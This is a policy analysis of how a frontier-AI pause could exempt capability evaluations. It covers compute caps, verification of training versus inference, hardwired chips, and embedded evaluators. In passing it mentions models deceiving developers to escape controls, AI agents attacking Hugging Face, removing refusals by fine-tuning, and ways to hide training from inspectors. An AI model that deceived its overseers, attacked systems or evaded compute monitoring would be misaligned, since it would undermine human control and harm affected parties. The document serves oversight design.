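The earliest bill from the New York State Senate had the strictest wording, "reasonably necessary," which lets a regulator ask whether less access would have been enough. The version Hochul first signed, also published by the Senate, dropped this condition and exempted evaluation as a category. The exemption included evaluating other frontier models, which is useful because developers often use one model to grade another.

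"Primary purpose" is looser in a different way, because it allows secondary purposes. A developer could give a company early access mainly to get test results while the company also used the model for paid work. Under a transparency law, the harm is that the public gets a report late, but under a pause, the same wording could permit the activity the law was meant to stop. The phrase also treats developing and evaluating alike, which makes it unsuitable for a law that bans development.

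The amended act no longer counts a developer's own use of a model as deployment, so internal tests don't need an exemption. Large developers must instead send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Its method of counting computation is worth borrowing. The total for a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The MIRI draft caps each run, but its definitions do not require anyone to add the runs together, so an evaluator could retrain the same model five times, staying just under the cap each time.

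The act's definition of a critical safety incident also exempts some evaluations. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if it does so in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exemption, a test that elicited deception could create a reportable incident, which would give developers a reason not to run it. The exemption is narrow, so unexpected deception in an unrelated test could still be reportable.

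A third exemption covers accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI. Exempting a type of institution would be risky in a pause, since a developer could pay a university to train a model that the developer was barred from training.

### Four hard cases

The differences between these texts matter most when an evaluation goes beyond running a model as its developer supplied it.

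| Evaluation | MIRI draft | PauseAI proposal | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting an old model with new tools | Not training, but inventing the tools may be restricted research | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fine-tuning away refusals | Free up to 10²² FLOP | Unclear | Allowed; adds to the model's total |
| Reinforcement learning to find a worst case | Approval above 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²³ | Unclear | Allowed; adds to the model's total |
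| Training a new model only to measure it | Approval above 10²² FLOP; carveout needed above 10²⁴ | Banned beyond GPT-4's level without a guarantee of safety | Allowed; no report unless deployed |

An evaluator who writes much better tools for prompting an old model could be running the model legally while doing prohibited research. Prompting does not change the model's parameters, and one of the MIRI draft's definitions explicitly excludes it from the methods used to create frontier models. However, the draft separately bans some research. Its text lists improvements to training methods, but the commentary by Scher and colleagues also counts advances in the algorithms used for inference, which might cover the evaluator's tools.

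The drafters have some reason for concern, since better tools almost doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a test of software bugs. But they also want the technical body to track new prompting methods as part of the Article XIII tests, so forbidding evaluators to look for the same methods would make little sense. PauseAI suggests a narrower restriction as a possible long-term policy, limiting the publication of techniques that greatly increase what existing models can do. Evaluators could then develop and use such a technique but might have to keep the details confidential.

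Fine-tuning away refusals is training under any ordinary definition, but it can take very little computation. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. That is less than a hundredth of the level at which the MIRI draft requires a report, so anyone could do it without reporting it. Leaving such training unreported is consistent with the draft's aim of preventing superintelligence, but a government more worried about criminals and terrorists might want to know who was removing refusals from models.

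### The gpt-oss worst-case study

OpenAI has published an example of the third case, in which evaluators use reinforcement learning to see how dangerous a model could become. In August 2025 it released two gpt-oss models that anyone could download and retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the larger one before release. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but could not build one like it from scratch. They then retrained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's most effective training methods.

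The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking, with 264 challenges from security competitions. They compared the results with three open models and o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields.

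The biology training raised the model's scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3.

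After the hacking training, scores on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor management of time and tools, that the training did not fix.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI released the ordinary models and withheld the retrained ones. The study was a serious attempt to measure the worst case, but its results are not an upper bound. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology data OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training.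 They also did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those.

A study like this could reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, the imagined attacker's $1 million budget buys about 330,000 chip-hours, enough for roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume. Reinforcement learning usually uses chips less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that rate the run would reach the cap. An evaluator who wanted to match the attacker would need an exception.

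A pause would also change the kind of attacker that evaluators should imagine. The MIRI draft puts every group of more than 16 H100s under monitoring. If the monitoring worked, an attacker hiding from inspectors would have at most 16 chips and could reach about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Evaluators could simulate that attacker under a modest exemption. They would need a larger one only to cover the risk that a government cheats or leaves the agreement.

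Another problem is that the draft's list of permitted techniques may exclude the best evaluation methods. OpenAI used its best internal methods because a weaker method might have missed a danger. The draft's exception for evaluations does not mention the list, so evaluators would have to use other methods if those were not on it. The technical body can also halt a run that shows worrying capabilities, but evaluators do worst-case runs to look for such capabilities. Stopping then could be right, since the evaluators would already know that the model could acquire the ability. But the rules should let them test and record what they have before they stop.

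### Training a new model only to measure it

In the fourth case, a developer asks to train a successor model, promises not to release it, and says that training it is the only way to learn what it could do. The last claim may be true, but the run produces the same model whatever the developer's purpose, and thieves could steal it or the developer could later decide to release it. Even if neither happened, the developer would have learned how to build it.

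Researchers who train small models for forecasting would stay far below the MIRI draft's limits, so the exemption would help only those who wanted to train models above them. If governments decide that the knowledge gained from such models is worth the danger, they should change the limits openly, after debating them. A company should not be able to get the same result by applying for permission to run a test.

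### The loophole objection and the replies to it

Even without the fourth case, an exemption can become a way to continue development. A company might get permission to find out the worst an existing model could do, train it heavily on programming, and end up with a model that programs better. The company could then sell that model, use it for its own research, or train its next model on the improved model's answers, while all its paperwork described an evaluation. This is why the AI Futures Project was prepared to drop exemptions that companies could easily game.

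The usual reply is a purpose test, but its effect depends on how strict it is. New York's "primary purpose" standard would exempt the company if it also wanted the test results. A "sole purpose" standard could exclude good evaluations such as the gpt-oss study, whose results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release a product. It is better to ask, as the court did about Japanese whaling, whether the design and scale of the work are reasonable for its stated aims. Under that test, an evaluator studying whether a model could help make a weapon would struggle to justify training it on customer service.

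A list of permitted methods, unlike a purpose test, prevents evaluators from inventing better ways to train models, which could help every later model and not only the one they test. But if the list leaves out methods that attackers already use, evaluators will underestimate the danger. A reasonable compromise would let evaluators use any method the developer was already using when the pause began, provided the regulator could inspect it, but would not let them develop new ones.

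Deleting the retrained model prevents anyone from selling or stealing it later, but it also prevents anyone from checking the result or testing the model again when better tools appear. The MIRI draft has a related tension, because the technical body can demand copies of models during and after training, and every additional copy needs protection. The regulator could store the model temporarily, with a deadline for deletion, which would allow further checks without leaving the model with the company that has the most to gain from it.

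A ban on reusing results is necessary because a company that deletes the model would still have the training data and the model's answers, and could use both to train another model. An inspector can search a company's training data for such material, but can't remove what its researchers have learned. For example, Wallace and colleagues found that roughly halving some of the biology data in pre-training had not noticeably weakened the model in biology, which is useful to know when planning another model. No rule will prevent all reuse of such knowledge. The ban should also have limits, since developers need the results to build better safeguards.

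Expiry dates limit the damage when a regulator makes a mistake. A permit for one experiment should end with that experiment, and the exemption itself should end unless legislators renew it. Each renewal would let legislators compare what companies promised with what they did. But an early expiry date gives little protection on its own, because a company needs only one successful training run.

None of these rules is enough alone. Rules that cover the trained model and its data are the easiest to enforce because inspectors can look for both. Purpose tests and lists of methods depend more on the regulator's judgment.

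### An illustrative clause

The following clause is only an illustration of how a legislature might combine these rules. Its numbers are placeholders.

1. A "capability evaluation" is work to find out what an AI model can do. It does not include work to improve a product or to prepare a new model.
2. Anyone may run a lawfully trained model for a capability evaluation, with any prompts or tools, and may develop new prompts and tools for that purpose.
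3. A licensed evaluator may further train a copy of an existing model after the regulator has approved a written plan. The plan must state the question, explain why running the model as it stands cannot answer it, and justify the method and amount of training.
4. All further training of a model for capability evaluations counts towards a single limit of 10²³ FLOP, including the computation that generates training examples. The regulator may raise the limit to 5 × 10²³ FLOP if a realistic attacker could do as much.
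5. The evaluator may use only training methods that the regulator has listed, or that the developer used before this law took effect and has disclosed to the regulator.
6. If the copy shows a dangerous capability named in the plan, the evaluator must stop training, record the result and inform the regulator.
7. Nobody may release or sell the copy or use it for any other purpose. Nobody may use the copy, its outputs or the evaluation's data to train another model, except a safeguard that only detects or blocks dangerous use.
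8. When the evaluation ends, the evaluator must transfer the copy to the regulator and delete all others. The regulator must delete its copy within 12 months unless it publishes a reason for keeping it.
9. This clause does not permit anyone to pre-train a model above the general limit.
10. Each approval ends after six months. An application without an answer is not approved, but the applicant may appeal after 30 days. This clause expires after two years unless the legislature renews it.

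The clause lets evaluators prompt old models with new tools without permission. It requires a plan for both kinds of retraining and prohibits the new model. It is stricter than the MIRI draft on small changes, because an evaluator would need approval to remove a model's refusals no matter how little computation that took. This would burden university researchers, who often work with small open models, so a legislature could reasonably exempt models far below the frontier.

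The higher limit in paragraph 4 is based on the estimate of what 16 hidden chips could do in a year. If the chip controls failed, that limit would be too low, and the regulator would need the legislature's permission to exceed it. Under the rule on unanswered applications, a slow regulator could delay urgent tests, as officials did when the American pause on virus research ran about two years longer than planned. The right of appeal would help only if whoever hears appeals has enough staff.

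## Limiting the computing power evaluators may use and checking its use

An inspector in a data centre can count chips and read a power meter but can't see how many floating-point operations (FLOP) the chips perform. To enforce a limit on retraining, a regulator has to estimate how much computation an evaluation needs, convert the estimate into chips and hours, and confirm that the chips did the work the evaluator described.

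### From a test plan to a number

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a model with 100 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. Many large models have several times more parameters in total. Processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, or about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP in total. The evaluator plans to run each of 228 tasks, the number in METR's suite, eight times, using 5 million tokens per run. That makes 1,824 runs and about 9.1 billion tokens.

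To find out how much better the model could become, the evaluator also retrains a copy by reinforcement learning. The copy generates 100 billion tokens while attempting the tasks, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, because the algorithm must also compute how each parameter affected the result.

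| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | 2 × 10¹¹ × 9.1 × 10⁹ tokens | 1.8 × 10²¹ | Not training, so no limit |
| Generating attempts | 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ tokens | 2 × 10²² | Part of the training run |
| Adjusting parameters | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ tokens | 6 × 10²² | Part of the training run |
| Reinforcement learning in total | 2 × 10²² + 6 × 10²² | 8 × 10²² | Needs inspectors' approval; 80% of the way to the post-training ban |

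The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't state whether generating the attempts counts towards the limit, but it probably does, because the draft's definition of a training run covers the whole process that optimises the parameters. Without the attempts, the total would be 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would still need approval. The draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so the evaluator can't reduce the count by using less precise numbers, which chips process faster.

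These estimates are rough because they leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, and assume that no run crashes. A sensible allowance would include a margin, but a margin of 50% would take this reinforcement learning run to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, above the ban's threshold.

Setting a limit on inference would be harder. AISI's hacking tests use up to 50 million tokens per run, and at that length the same 1,824 runs would take 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. A limit based on the shorter runs would force evaluators to stop early, and they might underestimate the model's capabilities. It would be better to limit only training and require evaluators to declare how much inference they use.

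### From a number to chips and hours

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in training, on Scher and colleagues' fairly optimistic assumptions. At that rate, the 1,824 test runs would take about 510 chip-hours. But generating text is usually much slower than training, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. At a tenth of the training rate, the tests would take about 5,100 chip-hours.

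Because of this difference, a dishonest evaluator with permission to use 5,100 chip-hours for testing could use them for training instead and perform about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, enough to need inspectors' approval under the draft. An inspector who checks only how long the chips ran would not detect this.

Some proposals would reserve a share of each company's computing power instead of counting FLOP. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares six rules for slowing down a frontier developer. One comes from the AI Futures Project, whose example guarantees 70% of computing power to customers and 25% to published safety research. For a company with 100,000 H100s, the safety share would be 25,000 chips, which could finish all the test runs in about 12 minutes and the reinforcement learning in about three hours. A share that large may suit safety research as a whole, but it would hardly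 limit evaluations.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also considers a pause in which computing power moves from capabilities work to safety research. This works only if someone can confirm that the chips are being used for safety research.

### What evaluators can do with 16 chips

The MIRI draft requires any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are within the limit, but three in the same building exceed it, as does a single GB200 NVL72, one of Nvidia's newer systems. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if the connection between them carries more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on a job together.

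Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would also have to update their registers at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, use them remotely, and still run existing models. An evaluator with a large cluster would therefore lose some privacy and convenience but could continue testing.

Below the limit, an evaluator can work without monitoring. Sixteen H100s would need about 13 days for the 1,824 runs at the slower rate. Memory is a tighter constraint than speed. The 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes in total, and a model has to fit in that with room left for the data it produces as it runs. A model with a trillion total parameters would just fit at one byte per parameter, which takes about 1,000 gigabytes, but not at two bytes, which takes about 2,000.

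Training needs more memory than testing. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,600 gigabytes even for a model with only 100 billion total parameters. The evaluator could save memory by freezing the original parameters and training a small added set. The reinforcement learning run would then take the 16 chips about six months. It would still need approval, because the draft's training limits apply wherever the chips are, but inspectors would probably not notice an unapproved run.

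Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. They think governments can easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and can probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They also suggest that the limit might have to fall to eight.

A limit of eight chips would still provide enough computing power for some forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Our 1,824 test runs would use nearly twice the computation such a method needs, so an allowance big enough for testing is also big enough for some research on better models.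 Researchers would need more chips to learn whether a method works at large scale, which would make them easier to detect at that stage.

Lowering the limit to eight H100s would hurt evaluators more. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Evaluators would have to either compress the model further, which might weaken it, or move to a monitored facility.

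### Telling training from inference

Most proposals for a pause let people keep using existing models, so AI chips will draw power whether or not anyone is cheating. If a pause switched off every AI chip, an inspector could detect cheating with only a power meter. A reader made this point in response to the announcement of Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements.

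Verification would usually start with the evaluator declaring each job, including the model, the code, the number of tokens and the chips it will use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that could report how much computation a job used without revealing other details about the job. Until such chips exist, inspectors have to compare the declaration with the facility's own logs.

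Inspectors can then repeat some of the declared jobs on hardware they trust and compare the results. This works fairly well for inference, because the same model given the same input and settings produces the same output apart from small differences in rounding. Inspectors need to repeat only a small share of the jobs. If 5% of the 1,824 runs were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But reruns check only the declared jobs. To rule out undeclared ones, inspectors also have to account for all of the chips' time, and the slow rate of inference makes that difficult.

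Traffic between chips can also help inspectors tell whether they are training a model or running a finished one. Chips training one model together must constantly exchange updates to its parameters, whereas separate copies of a finished model can answer questions independently. Sending 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, over a 25-gigabit-per-second connection takes 64 seconds. Conventional training on a large cluster exchanges that much data every few seconds, so inspectors could greatly slow such training by limiting the bandwidth between small groups of chips. Training methods that exchange data less often would weaken this check, which is one reason Scher suggests that an agreement might prohibit research on decentralised training.

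Power use can also help show what chips are being used for. Chips that train a model together tend to calculate and pause at the same moments, while the activity of chips that serve customers rises and falls with demand through the day. An evaluation consists of inference but runs at a steady rate with no customers, so a monitor trained to recognise customer traffic might mistake it for training.

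*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that software can currently use such signals to distinguish training from inference, but warns that this may become harder as the two grow more alike.

### Why reinforcement learning looks like inference

In the worked example, adjusting the parameters takes three-quarters of the FLOP. But generating the attempts is so much slower per FLOP that it takes about 56,000 of the 73,000 chip-hours, or 77%. Most of the chips are therefore doing ordinary inference for most of the run. Inference takes an even larger share of the chip-hours if the evaluator discards most of the attempts and trains only on the best.

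Limits on connections don't help much either. The chips that generate attempts need a fresh copy of the model only after each round of training, so a one-minute transfer adds little delay. A developer could generate attempts on many loosely connected clusters and train the model on one small, well-connected cluster. An inspector would have to find that cluster among a much larger number of chips that were only running a model.

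A developer could also generate training data during an evaluation and train on it months later. An ordinary evaluation produces thousands of scored attempts, which is the data reinforcement learning needs. If the developer saved the successful attempts and later trained on them, inspectors who watched the evaluation would have seen only genuine inference. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of using more inference depend on whether developers use it to serve customers or as part of an internal training programme. Inspectors can't tell which from the chips' signals, so they would have to track what happens to the data after the evaluation.

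### Inspectors now or secure chips later

Most of the technical tools for these checks are unfinished. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available within months. They saw little progress in the year after that estimate appeared. Once the technology was developed, manufacturers would need more time to produce new chips or modify old ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says there is not yet a comprehensive framework for governing the computing power used for inference.

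*Beyond Training* (2026) lists 20 ways to govern models while they run. They include mathematical proofs that an output came from a particular model and certificates from the chip describing the work it did. The certificates would depend on the same secure hardware that engineers have not yet finished.

A third approach is to build the limit into the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which parts of a chip need a digital licence to work. The licence contains a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old one, and the chip checks the licensing authority's signature against a key built permanently into its circuits. A regulator could issue licences that run out after the chip-hours in an approved test plan. That would prevent an evaluator from using more time than planned, but the evaluator could still use the approved time for training.

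AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't need to wait for any of this. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This access would be especially useful for monitoring evaluations, because a message asking colleagues to save the successful attempts for the next model would reveal what the chips' signals could not. But it would also expose each company's secrets to inspectors from a rival country, a problem that privacy-preserving chips would solve.

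Job lists, reruns and resident inspectors would probably be enough today to confirm that an honest evaluator in a declared facility stayed within an allowance of 8 × 10²² FLOP, though this would take a lot of staff. Even inspectors who read everything would have trouble with clusters they don't know about.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed building the limit into the chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday summarise the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available. The authors think such a "hardwired pause" could last a decade or more, depending on how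 quickly training becomes more efficient.

An inference-only chip restricts some of the operations that training needs. Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that manufacturers could also make such a chip run only approved models that have met safety standards. The strictest version has one model's parameters built into its circuits. Such chips already exist, but few companies want hardware for a model that will soon be out of date. A pause on new models would make these chips a better investment.

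The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and it relies on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. *The Closing Window* (2026) supports this part of the argument, finding that governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips.

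*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if countries keep adding computing power during a pause, a secret project can reach the old frontier sooner. A hardwired pause would also greatly reduce this risk if it made the added chips useless for training.

Making inference-only chips useless for training is still an engineering problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of such chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years. It warns that people could probably train on some of today's inference chips without much effort, so designers would have to make the new ones deliberately bad at training. A determined user might also improve a model by trial and error, changing its parameters slightly and keeping the changes that help. This is usually very inefficient, but it needs only inference, so a chip that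 accepts altered parameters would allow it.

Training-capable chips would continue to exist in "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use them for declared, transparent work. The effect on evaluations would depend on the kind of chip.

| Evaluation | Inference-only chip that loads approved models | Chip with one model built in | Scientific preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
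| Testing an approved model with new prompts and tools | Yes | Yes, for that model | Yes |
| Testing a version without refusals | Only if the regulator approves that version | No, unless it is the one built in | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning to find a worst case | Can generate attempts but not train on them | No | Yes |
| Training small models to make forecasts | No | No | Yes |
| Training a successor to a frontier model | No | No | Depends on the size and rules of the site |

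A regulator that approves only models that meet safety standards would normally reject a version without refusals, because it helps with any request. The regulator would therefore have to give evaluators chips or permissions that other users can't have. If most of the world's chips had a single model built in, evaluators would have to test these versions in a preserve where chips can run other models.

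A preserve for evaluations could be fairly small. In a year, a preserve with 100 H100s could complete about 12 reinforcement learning runs like the one in the example, or about 50 if inference-only chips elsewhere generated the attempts. By contrast, Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model.

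Even so, the same 100 chips running all year could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. That is about a seventh of the compute used to train GPT-4, but three times the MIRI draft's limit for a new model. Keeping the preserve small would stop evaluators from training a new frontier model but not from exceeding that limit, so inspectors would still have to check each job.

The early years would be the hardest. Until inference-only chips replaced the old ones, governments would have to verify that training-capable chips were not being used for training, and Fithian says the tools for this will probably take some time to become reliable. The census would also miss some old chips. Based on the earlier estimate of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, eight leftover H100s could fine-tune a 100-billion-parameter model to remove its refusals in about two hours. An evaluator with only inference-only chips could not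 modify the model the same way to study the result, and would have to wait for time in a preserve.

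## Choosing who may test, with what access, and who sees the results

An evaluator with chips and a permit still needs access to a model, and during a pause a handful of companies would hold nearly all the frontier models. Whoever drafts an exemption has to decide who may test, how much of the model and the company they may examine, and who sees the results.

### Four kinds of tester

Developers do much of the testing today. They know their own models best, and they can test a snapshot on the day they save it. But they also interpret the results, and Anthropic's narrower description of the novel-weapons threat showed how much can depend on interpretation. A pause would increase the temptation to interpret results favorably, since a reassuring result might end the pause sooner.

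A government institute such as Britain's AISI has no models to sell, and a legislature can give it the power to demand access. The institute may also be able to use secret information about weapons that officials would not want to give a company. However, a government that hopes its own companies will win has a reason to treat them leniently, as Japan did with the whaling programme it was responsible for licensing.

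Private bodies could test under a government licence. If several of them tested the same model, the regulator could compare their findings and withdraw the licence of any that did careless work. The main practical difficulty is the shortage of skilled testers. METR already had a backlog of unmeasured models in 2026, and licensing wouldn't increase the number of skilled testers.

An international agency would probably take longest to set up, but rival governments might both believe its results. Under Article XIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, officials of the agreement's technical body would test models at the body's own facilities or at ones it monitors. The parties to the agreement could receive summaries of the results, but nobody would gain access to another's model without the owner's consent.

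This protects the owners from each other. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the costs of verification, and the worst leak would be a tester taking a rival's model home. But a summary is hard to check. If the technical body told the Chinese government that an American model could not do AI research unaided, the government would have to trust the officials who ran the test, some of whom might be American. The draft already requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve larger training runs together. The same rule would work for tests. An official from each country would watch the same test runs and sign the same summary, and neither would leave with the model.

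### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei was not asking for a pause, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

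Evaluators who can only run a model can find out what it can do. Access inside the company also lets them find out whether the company's own tests were any good and, during a pause, whether the company is quietly training a successor, though much of that work is not capability evaluation.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, thinks outside testers need to be involved much earlier. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. Some of the danger also depends on things outsiders can't see, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the company's agents attacked a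 site for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation based on his proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Two of its five principles concern testers. One would require "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The other would make embedded evaluators compulsory. They could be government staff or come from licensed private organisations, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*.

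By then both leading companies had started to give outside evaluators access. METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessments mainly concern how models tend to behave and whether safeguards work, so during a pause they could supplement capability tests but not replace them.

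| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | If training stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Could continue with saved models, training records and internal use |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; the company's monitoring | Could continue with that run's records |
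| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Could continue |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Live monitoring would end |

Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This is the largest team whose size is public. Transluce's on-site pilot lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

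Apollo Research's assessment starts from specific claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert controls. The evaluators then look for evidence against that claim in the training data, the rewards the model received and the answers of partly trained versions. Evaluators could test a company's claims during a pause the same way. The company might claim that it had trained nothing above the limit since a given date, or that its newest model could not complete a particular kind of cyberattack, and the evaluators would try to disprove the claim.

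UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research's access to OpenAI covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo's researchers may talk to, although Apollo can suggest some.

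Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

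In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme, which he says nobody forced on OpenAI, but concludes that it falls short of the employee-like access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. He is right about the gap, and it matters for a pause because evidence of a forbidden training run would be easiest to find by talking to employees and reading their messages. An evaluator who may speak only to approved staff about an agreed list of models would probably never hear of a model that wasn't on the list.

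### Selection, money and power

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, doesn't think the comparison holds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) reports her comments to CNBC. Examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out its managers and, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators in the September essay could investigate and report, but not stop a company from training or releasing a model.

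Hill also objected to companies choosing their own evaluators. She said that if a company picks them, controls what they see and may ignore what they conclude, the result looks a lot like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without government help.

The November essay answers part of this. ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) reports that Amodei would let the state block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Evaluators would still only report, but to somebody with the power to act. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but complains that Amodei has not explained how to make mandatory tests effective. A company that dislikes the process could follow the letter of the rules and reveal very little.

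Independence is harder to legislate for, because the people who understand frontier models well enough to test them often have ties to the companies that build them. Critics have accused Anthropic of a conflict of interest over the evaluators it recommended. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, and OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's protocols do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

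Evaluators can depend on a company even if it doesn't pay them. They build their reputations on access to the newest models, and a company that can withdraw this access can influence them without making a threat. A regulator could reduce this dependence by assigning evaluators from a licensed list and paying them from a levy on all frontier developers. It should also require companies to get its consent before removing an evaluator. Evaluators could still grow too close to the companies they test. Hill concedes that bank examiners, despite all their powers, failed to prevent major collapses and often faced criticism for being too close to the banks.

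Some people in the industry suspect a different motive. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told Business Standard that American developers are losing ground to cheaper Chinese models and want barriers they can define themselves. Hill also warned that continuous supervision is expensive and favours large companies that can afford it. The objection has less force during a pause, when newcomers are not allowed to train frontier models anyway. It would regain that force when the pause ended if the established companies had spent years shaping the tests that everyone else then had to pass.

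### What each level of access reveals

The access testers need depends on the question. More access generally lets them learn more about a model, but it also gives a thief or a rival more to take.

| Access | What it can reveal | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | What a customer can get the model to do, and when it refuses | Little about the model, though the developer may see the test questions |
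| Version without refusals | Dangerous abilities that refusals hide | A willing assistant for anyone who steals the login |
| Fine-tuning | What an attacker could turn the model into | Dangerous copies, and hints about training methods |
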